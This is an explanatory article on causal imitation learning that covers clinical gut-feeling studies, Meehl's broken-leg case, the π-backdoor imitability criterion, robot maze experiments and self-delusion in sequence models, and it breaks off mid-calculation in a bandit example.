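# Decisions that depend on information the AI system never observes

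## What experts notice and records leave out

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn to make decisions from records of human decisions. Developers train treatment-planning systems on hospital charts, driving systems on logs of human drivers, and chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. The data contain what the person did and the parts of the situation that someone wrote down or a sensor logged, but not everything the person perceived. Doctors act on how a patient looks, and drivers on the tail light of the car ahead. When such a perception changes a decision but is not recorded, the system learns from the decision without the reason for it.

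Suppose a general practitioner examines a small boy with a fever, and the findings suggest a mild viral illness. But the boy does not laugh when the doctor plays with him, and his mother says this illness is unlike any he has had before. The doctor sends him to hospital. The chart contains his age, his temperature, the examination findings and the word "referred". An hour later a second child with identical findings goes home, and nothing in the two charts explains why only the first was referred.

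Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, measured how much information such impressions carry. At the end of consultations with 3,890 children in Flanders, doctors noted whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they could not tell why. On clinical grounds they judged 3,369 of the children not seriously ill, but six of these later entered hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of those six and roughly 44 of the 3,363 who turned out to have nothing serious, so the feeling was about 25 times as common among the seriously ill. Because there were only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 7.9 to 82. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high when a parent was concerned that the illness was different. The features on the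 study's form explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so the researchers also missed much of what the doctors responded to.

### Terms

The *record* is the system's logged data of situations, actions and sometimes outcomes. The *expert* is the skilled but fallible person whose decisions it contains. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. An *unrecorded cue* is something the expert perceived and used in deciding but that is missing from the record. If x stands for the recorded situation and u for the cue, the expert's policy depends on both x and u, but the system can learn only a policy that depends on x. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and point out that, as a result, when one recorded situation has led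 to two different actions, no policy that always gives the same action for the same x can match both.

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome. One example is how ill the boy is beyond what the chart shows. The doctor picks up on this from the boy's manner, so it affects the referral, and it also affects whether he gets worse. Not every unrecorded cue is a confounder. A doctor might refer a child because the family has no car and could not come back at night, which may have no bearing on the infection.

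The notation *do(a)* means that an action is set from outside, so it no longer carries information about what normally causes it. Suppose the doctors in the Flemish data had referred exactly the 46 low-risk children about whom they had a gut feeling. Two of those children had serious infections, so P(serious infection | refer) would be 4.3%. If a new rule instead sent all 3,369 low-risk children to hospital, six of them would have serious infections, and P(serious infection | do(refer)) would be 0.18%. Referral causes no infections in either case. The rate is higher under the doctors' own practice because their referrals depend on what they noticed about each child, while the rule refers every child regardless.

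### The broken-leg case

Psychologists argued about decisive facts missing from formulas well before anyone trained a machine on clinical charts. In a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the clinicians' side its best example. Grove and Meehl (1996) restate it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. An equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Anyone would discard the equation's figure, since the injury keeps him from going and is too rare for the equation to include.

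Meehl warned that people far too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact outside the formula that justifies overriding it. Grove and Meehl support the warning with arithmetic. If a clinician and a formula each predict one of two outcomes in 100 cases and agree on 80, exactly one of them is right in each of the other 20. The clinician is therefore more accurate overall only if right in at least 11 of those 20. Grove and Meehl also report on 136 comparative studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

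That conclusion is somewhat too strong. In the tied studies, the arithmetic implies only that clinicians were right in about half of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl also concede that in many disagreements the clinician has no special fact and is weighing the same facts badly, or differently from one day to the next. Such errors could outweigh a smaller number of well-founded overrides, and Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised setting a high threshold for overriding. A hip cast meets it easily because both the fact and its consequence are certain. With a mother's unease, neither is certain, as the 44 false alarms in Flanders show.

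Another reason the 136 studies do not prove that experts notice nothing of value is that a formula can be more accurate than an expert and still lack information the expert has. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded feature, an unrecorded one and some noise. The formula uses the recorded feature precisely. The expert perceives only whether each feature is positive or negative, and adds some noise of their own. For some distributions of these quantities, the formula is much more accurate, yet the expert's prediction still contains information that no formula could extract from the record. Comparing accuracy therefore does not show whether an expert has extra information, which has to be tested separately using outcomes.

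Physicians at the bedside sometimes predict better than tools that rely on recorded data. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) covers 2,484 encounters with critically ill emergency patients. Physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 15 minutes after each patient arrived. Each method was judged by the chance that it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. That chance was 0.90 for the physicians, 0.84 for a regression model fitted to the recorded data, and about 0.67 for the standard screening scores. The outcome was a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, which the physicians' early suspicion may have influenced, so the true gap could be smaller.

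### Who has the cue, and when

Missing information can take several forms that call for different treatment. In the boy's case, the doctor notices the cue, but the system has only the chart. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give a commercial equivalent in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. Airline staff set profit margins knowing about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset omits.

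The information may also be unknown to everyone. The boy's blood may already contain bacteria that no one has tested for. In the airline example, fluctuating operating costs change the actual ticket prices, but the staff do not know the costs when they set the margin. A system that treats those price changes as deliberate will copy random variation.

A system may be trained with a cue that it won't have in use. Suppose a developer trains a system on the Flemish data, including the gut feelings, and installs it in practices whose charts don't record them. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem in a patient-scheduling experiment. The "expert" is an optimisation procedure that has the list of future arrivals, and it almost never turns away a high-priority patient. The learned policy must accept or reject patients without the list, which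 hurts its performance however well the training goes. In cases like these, the developer at least has the missing information, and can delete it from the data to measure how much worse the system does without it.

The system may also have information that the person lacks. The essay *Medical AI* acknowledges that AI tools flag patterns in scans and pathology slides that experts miss. A doctor cannot have based a decision on a pattern they never perceived, so an explanation of that decision does not need to include it. From here on, the subject is cases where the doctor notices something missing from the chart, which is all the system has.

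### Cue, action and objective

An expert can look inconsistent when the records omit all or part of an action, just as when they omit a cue. Suppose the doctor sends two similar children home but tells one mother to bring her child back that evening for a second look. If the chart contains only "sent home" for both, it omits that instruction. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) deals with a severe form of this problem. ECMO is a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body, and the raw data don't include explicit times for the clinicians' interventions. The researchers therefore infer an action whenever a control setting changes by more than a threshold that physicians chose. If two clinicians make nearly the same adjustment but only one exceeds the threshold, they can appear to disagree.

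Records may also leave out the clinician's objective. Two doctors in the same practice could notice the same things in the same child and still decide differently, because one fears missing meningitis and the other wants to spare families unnecessary nights in hospital. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) raises the possibility that cancer specialists differ systematically in how they weigh the intensity of treatment against its toxicity. A larger dataset can then make the problem harder, because it includes more clinicians and therefore more policies, each of them defensible.

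The remedy for a missing cue is better information about the patient, for a missing action it is better logging, and for a missing objective it is information about the doctor. If the record identifies the doctor, a rough check is to compare each doctor's decisions only with her own. Variation that disappears in this comparison suggests that doctors have different objectives, while variation that remains suggests another cause. The check is rough because doctors also differ in what they notice and one doctor's goals may shift. Benac and colleagues add mistaken beliefs and imperfect planning to the reasons a competent person's choices can look poor.

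### One record, two worlds

Even when the action is logged correctly and everyone shares the same objective, the record may not show whether an unrecorded cue exists. Benac and colleagues give an example with two treatments. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the measurement. An analyst with only the dataset could just as reasonably conclude that B is best for everyone and that doctors err a quarter of the time.

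| World | How doctors choose | Treatments in the record | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts use a cue | A if blood pressure is low, B if it is high | 25% A, 75% B | 100% |
| Experts vary at random | B is best for all, but doctors pick A a quarter of the time for no medical reason | 25% A, 75% B | 75% |

The chance of A in a given recorded situation is an average over the values of the cue:

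P(A | x) = P(A | x, low) · P(low | x) + P(A | x, high) · P(high | x)

If doctors use the cue, this is 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25. If they vary at random, it is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.25. Provided each patient appears once, any sequence of treatments, however long, is equally probable in both worlds. More patients make the estimate of the 25% figure more precise, reducing its standard error from about 4 percentage points with a hundred patients to about 0.04 with a million, but this doesn't help distinguish the two worlds because the figure is the same in both. More generally, Shao and colleagues state that it is usually impossible to recover the expert's policy from such data without further assumptions.

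Analysts therefore rely partly on trust when they judge whether clinicians' unexplained choices were mistakes or reflected unrecorded information. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' choices to be near-optimal. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) assumes instead that hospital records mix clinicians who intervene well with others who are late, inconsistent or wrong, and it aims to imitate the best of them. Both assumptions are reasonable, and each probably holds for some patients in any large hospital. The risk in the second is that an apparent error may be a response to something the clinician noticed but didn't record.

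Other data can help, especially data on the cue itself and on what happened afterwards. The Flemish study had both, and its doctors' gut feelings were informative. A larger English study reached a different result. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling about 20% of them, compared with about 3% in Flanders, and they prescribed antibiotics and made referrals more often when they had the feeling. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including recorded symptoms and signs, the feeling did not predict deterioration or hospital admission.

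This seems to fit Meehl's warning, though the two studies are not quite comparable. The English form covered dozens of symptoms and signs, so it may have captured much of what the clinicians were responding to. Whether a cue counts as unrecorded depends on which record is used. The clinicians also acted on their feelings, and treatment that worked would have weakened the link between those feelings and the outcome.

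Richer recording captures more of what experts notice, but not all of it. Some doctors now use ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family physicians in the Toronto area in late 2024. The tools prompted physicians to say their clinical reasoning aloud, so some cues they used to keep to themselves can now get into the notes. But 14 of the 17 described notes that left out what nobody had said, such as a patient pointing to the place that hurts.

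## When copying an expert's recorded actions fails

The most direct way to turn the notes into a policy is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a system to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation and then has it act on those predictions. A clone of the Flemish doctors would learn how often they refer children with a given chart and would refer such children at the same rate. The method needs no data on outcomes and no statement of what the doctors want to achieve. But it assumes that the doctors are worth copying and, less obviously, that the doctors and the system see the same things.

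Cloning is sound when the system sees everything the expert sees. In any situation, the system takes each action as often as the expert would, so each outcome is as likely as it would be with the expert. When the expert sees more, a clone can match how often the expert took each action in the record and still do worse. The difference between the expert's performance and the clone's is called the *imitation gap*.

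In the two-treatment example of Benac and colleagues, if the doctors go by a blood pressure reading that the clone doesn't observe, the clone gives A to a random quarter of patients instead of the quarter who need it. It is right for 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of patients, which is worse than giving everyone B. If the doctors vary at random, the same clone is right for 75% of patients, as often as the doctors are. The clone predicts the doctors' choices equally well in both cases, so checking its predictions against those choices can't tell the cases apart.

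### The tail light

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a case where the loss is as large as possible. Drones film a motorway from above, and a developer wants to use the footage to learn when a car should accelerate. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the car and the one in front, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver watches.

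Zhang and colleagues write Z for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the tail light, X for the driver's action and Y for the reward, a score that nobody records. U stands for whatever else affects the light. Each variable is 0 or 1, and Z and U are independent fair coin tosses. Xor gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so anything xor itself is 0.

- L = Z xor U
- X = Z xor (not L)
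- Y = X xor Z xor L

Substituting the second line into the third gives Y = Z xor (not L) xor Z xor L. The two Zs cancel, and (not L) xor L is always 1, so the driver scores 1 every time.

Substituting the first line into the second cancels the Zs again, leaving X = not U. The driver's action depends only on a coin toss that the footage doesn't show, so P(X = 1 | Z) is 0.5 whether Z is 0 or 1. A perfect clone therefore picks each action with probability 0.5, independently of U.

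| Z | U | Tail light L | Driver's action X | Driver's score | Clone's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In each row, one action scores 1 and the other scores 0, and the clone picks the right one half the time. The right action is always "not U", but Z carries no information about U, so every policy based on Z scores 0.5. More footage, a cleverer use of it, or a larger network would not raise the score.

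Nobody drives the way the equations describe. When Z is 1, the driver accelerates because the light is on. The equations also make the light indispensable, whereas on a real road, speeds and positions would reveal much of the same information. The example proves that the gap can be as large as the difference between perfect driving and a coin toss, but it doesn't show that the gap is usually that large.

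### Imitability

Zhang and colleagues use a *causal diagram* to determine when a developer can be certain that there is no gap. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and a two-headed arrow means that the two share an unrecorded common cause. The diagram contains no numbers, so many different models of the world fit the same diagram. Letting a policy π choose the action, written do(π), means deleting the arrows into the action, drawing new ones from the variables π uses, and leaving everything else unchanged.

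Let P(y) be the distribution of rewards under the expert. It is *imitable* if there is a policy π, computable from the record alone, for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram.

This requirement is hard to meet because it must hold in every model. If the doctors in the two-treatment example use blood pressure, they are right every time, but a policy without the measurement can be right at most 75% of the time. The record is consistent with that possibility, so the doctors' performance is not imitable.

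The definition requires only that the system match the expert, so a faithful copy of a mediocre doctor satisfies it. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) add partial knowledge of the reward and derive policies that can consistently beat the expert.

### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues give a test for imitability that uses only the diagram. Erase every arrow that leaves the action X. Any connection that remains between X and the reward Y must run backwards, through the causes of X. Then look for a set C of recorded variables, available to the system when it acts, that blocks all of those connections. In symbols, C has to satisfy

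C ⊆ Pa(Π) and (Y ⊥ X | C) in G_X̲

where Pa(Π) is the set of variables the policy may use, G_X̲ is the diagram without the arrows leaving X, and ⊥ means "is independent of". This is the *π-backdoor criterion*. If such a set exists, the imitating policy is π(x | c) = P(x | c), which is behaviour cloning with C as the only input.

Holding B fixed blocks the connection between A and D through B if B passes an influence along (A → B → D) or is a common cause (A ← B → D). If B is a common effect (A → B ← D), holding it fixed creates a connection that wasn't there before. Suppose a doctor refers children who look unwell and also children whose families have no car. Looking unwell and having no car may be unrelated among all children, but among referred children, learning that a family has a car makes it likely that the child looked unwell. Giving a clone an extra recorded input can therefore make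 it worse, because that input may be a common effect.

The criterion is sufficient because the expert's results split into factors, only one of which depends on who is choosing:

P(y) = Σ P(c) · P(x | c) · P(y | do(x), c), summed over x and c.

The first factor is how often each situation arises, and the last is what the action leads to in that situation. Replacing the expert with the system changes only the middle factor. If π(x | c) equals P(x | c), the sum is unchanged, and the system's results match the expert's. The developer doesn't need to know the last factor, so it doesn't matter that nobody recorded Y.

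To show that the criterion is also necessary, Zhang and colleagues take any diagram that fails it and build a model in which no policy matches the expert's results. If no set of inputs blocks the backward connections, a chain of hidden common causes links X to Y. They make each hidden cause a fair coin toss and each other variable the xor of its inputs. Every coin then reaches Y along two routes and cancels out, so Y never varies when the expert chooses X. When the system chooses X instead, it cuts one of those routes. A coin that used to cancel now determines Y, and nothing the policy can use carries information about that coin. Y then matches the expert's value half the time. The tail-light equations rely on the same cancellation.

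A failed test is therefore a worst-case finding. Some world with that diagram defeats every policy, though the actual world may be kinder.

### When a missing cue does no harm

In the tail-light diagram, no set of inputs blocks the route X ← L → Y because L is not in the footage, so the driver's performance is not imitable. If we remove the arrow from L to Y, the light affects the score only through the driver's reaction, and every remaining connection passes through Z. The set {Z} then satisfies the criterion, and a clone that uses P(x | z) matches the driver, even though the driver still watches the light and the footage still omits it.

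This is less reassuring than it looks, because people mostly attend to cues that help them. Without the arrow from L to Y, the light doesn't affect the score once Z and the action are fixed, so a driver who already knew Z would gain nothing by looking at it. Experts do sometimes respond to such cues. A doctor might choose between two equivalent brands of a drug according to which sample is on her desk, and a clone that prescribes the brands in the same proportions will serve her patients just as well.

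Whether an unobserved fact matters also depends on how the outcome is defined. A family's lack of a car may not affect the child's infection, but it does affect the outcome if that includes whether the child can get back to hospital at night. A clone that refers the same share of children as the expert, but chooses them at random, will send home some children whose families have no car.

Leaving out a useful cue can also be harmless if the record contains the conditions that the cue depends on. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a self-driving car with no microphone that learns from drivers who can hear horns. The driver acts on the horn, which depends on traffic in front, behind and to the side. If cameras cover all three directions, the system can work out what the driver heard and copy the response perfectly.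 Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a case in which an extra input makes the clone worse. They added the braking of a car in the left lane to the data in the motorway example. The tail light influences both that car and the driver, while the unrecorded weather influences both that car's braking and the reward. Because the braking (W) is a common effect of the tail light (L) and the weather, using it opens the route X ← L → W ↔ Y. The total difference in probabilities between the clone's and the driver's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the clone used only the front car's speed, and 0.2937 when it also used the braking.

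### Copying an expert and estimating a policy's effect

Zhang and colleagues show with two examples that someone may be able to copy an expert without being able to say how well the copy will do, and may be able to predict a policy's results without being able to find a policy that matches the expert.

In one example, the action X affects an intermediate variable W, which affects the reward Y, and there are no hidden common causes. Nobody records Y. A system that takes each action as often as the expert does will get the same distribution of rewards, so copying works. But without data on Y, no one can determine those rewards, for the copy or for any other policy. The developer knows only that the system performs as well as the expert.

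In the other example the chain is the same and Y is in the data, but a hidden U influences both X and Y. Take X = U, W = X and Y = U xor (not W), with U a fair coin toss. The expert always scores 1. A system that cannot see U scores 0.5 under any policy, so copying fails. Yet for this diagram, provided W varies enough for each action, an analyst can calculate what any action would lead to. The *front-door formula* does it in two steps, from the action to W and from W to the reward:

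P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)

The inner sum averages over the actions x′ that experts took, which removes the influence of U. Predicting the system's results accurately still does not guarantee a policy that matches the expert.

Such estimates sometimes let a system match the expert even in a case that fails the criterion. Zhang and colleagues keep the same diagram but change the numbers, so that the expert scores 1 with probability 0.82. The front-door formula gives the same 0.82 for always choosing action 0, so a system that does this matches the expert. The expert chose 0 only 82% of the time, and a clone that copied this frequency would score only about 0.70.

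If Y itself is not recorded, the system can instead try to reproduce the distribution of a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on Y passes. In a simulation that used images of handwritten digits as this intermediate variable, the resulting distribution of rewards differed from the expert's by 0.063, compared with 0.19 for cloning.

### Several decisions in a row

A motorway journey or a hospital stay involves many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Kumor and colleagues show that checking each decision separately is not enough.

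In their example, U₁ and U₂ are hidden coin tosses. The expert's first action X₁ equals U₁. A recorded variable Z then equals U₁ xor U₂, and the expert's second action X₂ equals Z. The reward is 1 when X₁ xor X₂ xor U₂ is 0, so the expert always earns it. A system that sees Z can copy the second action exactly, but it has to guess the first. Copying then earns the reward only when the guess matches U₁, which happens half the time, and any other policy also averages 0.5. The example satisfies the standard sequential condition for estimating effects, which again does not guarantee that copying will work.

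The right test works backwards from the last decision. For each action Xᵢ, redraw the diagram with all later actions already under the system's control, each with arrows only from its own chosen inputs. Call this diagram G′ᵢ. The action passes if a set of recorded inputs Cᵢ, available at that moment, meets one of two conditions:

- (Xᵢ ⊥ Y | Cᵢ) in G′ᵢ once the arrows leaving Xᵢ are gone, which is the single-decision test again; or
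- Xᵢ is not an ancestor of Y in G′ᵢ, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from it to the reward any longer.

The second condition allows for recovery from early mistakes. Suppose the system must make its first choice without seeing the cue the expert used, and the expert's second choice depended on a consequence of the first. If the system instead bases its second choice on another suitable variable that its first guess could not have affected, that guess may stop mattering, provided the variable is known before the second choice. Kumor and colleagues prove that this sequential criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and they give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs without trying every combination. Inferring the hidden cue itself during the episode is a different remedy with its own risks.

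Their simulations also give a rough estimate of the average gap between expert and clone. For each of four diagrams, they drew 10,000 models at random and cloned the expert with different sets of inputs. The average gap was 0.13 to 0.27 percentage points where the inputs were wrong, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 from sampling error alone. It was 0.19 points for the one diagram that fails the criterion.

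Those gaps are far smaller than the 50-point gap in the tail-light example, probably partly because the random draw covered the expert's behaviour as well as the environment. An expert whose responses to a cue are random gains little from the cue, so a clone loses little by missing it. Skilled people respond to cues in ways that improve their results, so the random models probably understate the loss from copying a good expert, just as the xor models overstate it.

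### Walking robots and a misleading compass

Until recently, researchers had applied these methods only to small problems. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) apply them to two simulated robots that walk through mazes. One is a four-legged "ant" with eight controllable joints, whose attempts last up to 1,000 steps. The other is a humanoid with 21 joints, whose attempts last up to 2,000 steps.

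In the ant task, the expert can sense which way its body is facing, but the system that learns from it has a compass instead. A hidden wind deflects the compass, pushes the robot and affects the reward. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but the wind changes once the system is in use. In the humanoid task, the system can't observe the speed of the body's centre of mass and instead has a vibration sensor that hidden tremors disturb. The sequential criterion excludes the compass and the vibration sensor from the inputs because both are common effects.

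Applying the criterion to all 2,000 steps takes about four hours of computation, and the list of inputs keeps growing. Tagor and colleagues instead apply it to a short window, ten steps for the ant and two for the humanoid, and reuse the result throughout, which takes seconds. They prove that this is valid if hidden influences reach back no further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step.

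Cloning can fail even with the right inputs, because small errors add up until the robot reaches a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to copy. Tagor and colleagues therefore combine the criterion with two methods that let the robot practise. SQIL gives a reward for steps from the expert's demonstrations and none for the robot's own. IQ-Learn infers a reward that is consistent with the expert's behaviour. The team compares both with plain behaviour cloning and with GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. They run each method once with the inputs the criterion selects and once with every available sensor.

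| Share of attempts that reach the goal (%) | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| SQIL, selected inputs | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn, selected inputs | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Cloning, selected inputs | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| GAIL, selected inputs | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
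| SQIL, all sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn, all sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, all sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL, all sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column is weak evidence, because even the expert rarely reaches the goal and the evaluations used only 100 attempts. The pattern is clear in both ant mazes.

But these results are mainly evidence about the misleading sensor, not the missing cue. Both versions of every method lack the ant's orientation, and Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that without it the task fails the strict test of full imitability. The versions with selected inputs still come close to the expert, because position, joint angles and velocities are enough to navigate by.

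The all-sensor versions fail because the wind changes. When the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations, they did about as well as the versions with selected inputs, and sometimes better, because the compass helped predict the expert's actions. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass's deflection to 15% of its usual strength, SQIL with all sensors reached the goal in 80.2% of attempts in the medium ant maze, against 86.5% with selected inputs. At 50% strength, the all-sensor version never reached the goal. A developer who tests a clone only under the experts' conditions would not discover the fault.

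They also give a small example in which a robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather, and an exposed one, which succeeds only when there is no wind. During the demonstrations it is calm 75% of the time, so the routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever it is facing. A system that follows the compass succeeds 68.8% of the time in those conditions. If the wind then blows 75% of the time, its success rate falls to 39.6%. A system that ignores the compass and takes each route as often as the expert did would succeed 58.3% of the time in that wind, as would the expert.

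When the conditions in training differ from those in use, a common remedy is to give some demonstrations more weight. Tagor and colleagues prove that this cannot help here. The compass reading is the best guide to the expert's choice in every recorded situation, so the system still follows it whatever the weights are.

### Where the diagram comes from

All of this requires a causal diagram. The researchers who built the mazes knew every arrow because they had written the code for the wind and the compass, but there is no such code for a children's ward. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the available data, and that some can't be tested with any data. The two-treatment record is an example. Tagor and colleagues warn that if the diagram omits an arrow from a hidden variable to the action, the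 method can select the wrong inputs and produce a biased policy.

Kumor and colleagues reply that the diagram is "a fundamental requirement". An agent that acts in a world with hidden variables has to learn about them from something other than its observations. Developers who use ordinary cloning also assume a diagram, in effect, in which the record contains everything that influenced the expert. Kumor and colleagues are right that everyone needs a diagram, but a developer could still have the wrong one.

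A better reply is that it takes much more knowledge to conclude that copying is safe than to conclude that it comes with no guarantee. One unrecorded factor that the expert responds to and that bears on the outcome is enough to rule out a guarantee, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. Doctors can often vouch for such a factor from their own experience, as with the look of a sick child. To conclude that copying is safe, someone has to argue that no such factor exists, which the record cannot confirm. In medicine, then, the objection casts serious doubt on a finding that copying is safe, but little on a finding that it has no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee doesn't determine the size of the loss, and the maze results suggest that it can be modest.

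*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, a 2025 paper, takes a step toward learning the diagram from data by modeling a robot's policy as a causal graph over its observations and actions. But the model assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. Tagor and colleagues regard combining causal discovery with policy learning as an open problem.

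Other methods do not need the diagram. Shao and colleagues, for instance, use the earlier history of each episode as an instrument, a source of variation unrelated to the hidden noise, while other researchers derive only bounds. Tagor and colleagues note that such methods usually require stronger assumptions about how the hidden influences behave, for example that they simply add to the action or fade after a few steps. These methods are an improvement if people who know the setting can defend those assumptions better than they can defend the diagram.

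Those people may also know things that an ordinary diagram cannot represent, such as that a tail light matters only when the car in front is close. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the analysis to facts of this kind. It also notes that, for an ordinary diagram, imitability can be decided with a single check for which fast algorithms exist. A developer who is unsure which of several diagrams is right can therefore test them all and, when one fails, see which missing variable is responsible. The next step is to record that variable or something that reveals it. In the car-horn example, side cameras provide enough information without a microphone.

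## Systems that treat their own guesses as an expert's knowledge

A system that lacks a piece of information at the start of an episode can sometimes infer it from what happens next. A car without a weather forecast can detect that its wheels are slipping, and a treatment-planning system receives data on how the patient responds to the first dose. An obvious way to use this evidence is to train a clone to predict the expert's next action from all the earlier actions and results in the episode. Its predictions about experts then improve, because an expert's earlier actions are clues to what the expert knew.

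When the clone acts, the past actions it sees are its own and carry no such clues. *Self-delusion* is the error of treating them as an informed expert's choices. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. A car trained on their journeys without access to the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that the road is not icy.

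### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with a single choice between two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box that someone opens. The records come from an expert who knows θ and always opens the box with the prize, but they include only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

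Suppose a system trained on these records watches the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The system then predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because no expert in the records ever found a frog.

Now the system has to choose a box itself. It still predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either box, so it picks at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picked, although it will find a frog half the time.

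The mistake is in the factor P(a | θ), which is 1 for the right box and 0 for the wrong one. It describes how the expert's choice depends on the location of the prize, and the system's choice doesn't depend on that at all. Writing do(a) for the system's own action replaces both values with the same number, here ½:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The probability of a prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is correct. Opening the box still reveals where the prize is, since a frog in box 1 means that the prize is in box 2. So the system can learn from the result of its action but not from having taken it. Without the correction, it can't learn even from the result, because it gave the frog a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for an observation with zero probability.

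Ortega and colleagues note that the correction makes no difference if the system can see θ or if its other observations reveal it. The correction also depends on the causal order. If opening a box determined where the prize went, the system's choice would be evidence about the prize, and the original calculation would be right.

### Latching onto the first arm

In the frog example, one try exposes the error, but when results are noisier, the error can last indefinitely. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a *bandit*, a row of slot-machine arms that a player pulls repeatedly. One of five arms is correct for the whole episode. Each pull produces a plus or a minus to show whether the arm was correct, but this signal is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct arm and usually pulls it, with occasional random mistakes.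 The system has only the history of pulls and signals.

Let c be the correct arm, aᵢ the arm pulled on turn i, oᵢ the signal that followed and π_E the expert's policy. A clone trained on the expert's records in effect computes

p_off(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Π π_E(aᵢ | c) · P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

whereas a system that treats its own pulls as interventions computes

p_on(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Π P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

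The labels stand for *off-policy* learning, which uses only someone else's behaviour, and *on-policy* learning, which uses the system's own. Each system then acts as the expert would, averaged over its beliefs about c. The two formulas differ only in the term π_E(aᵢ | c), the probability that an expert would have pulled arm aᵢ if c were the correct arm.

Ortega and colleagues use a version in which the expert pulls the correct arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The correct arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. If the system pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing, the first formula gives arm 3 a probability of

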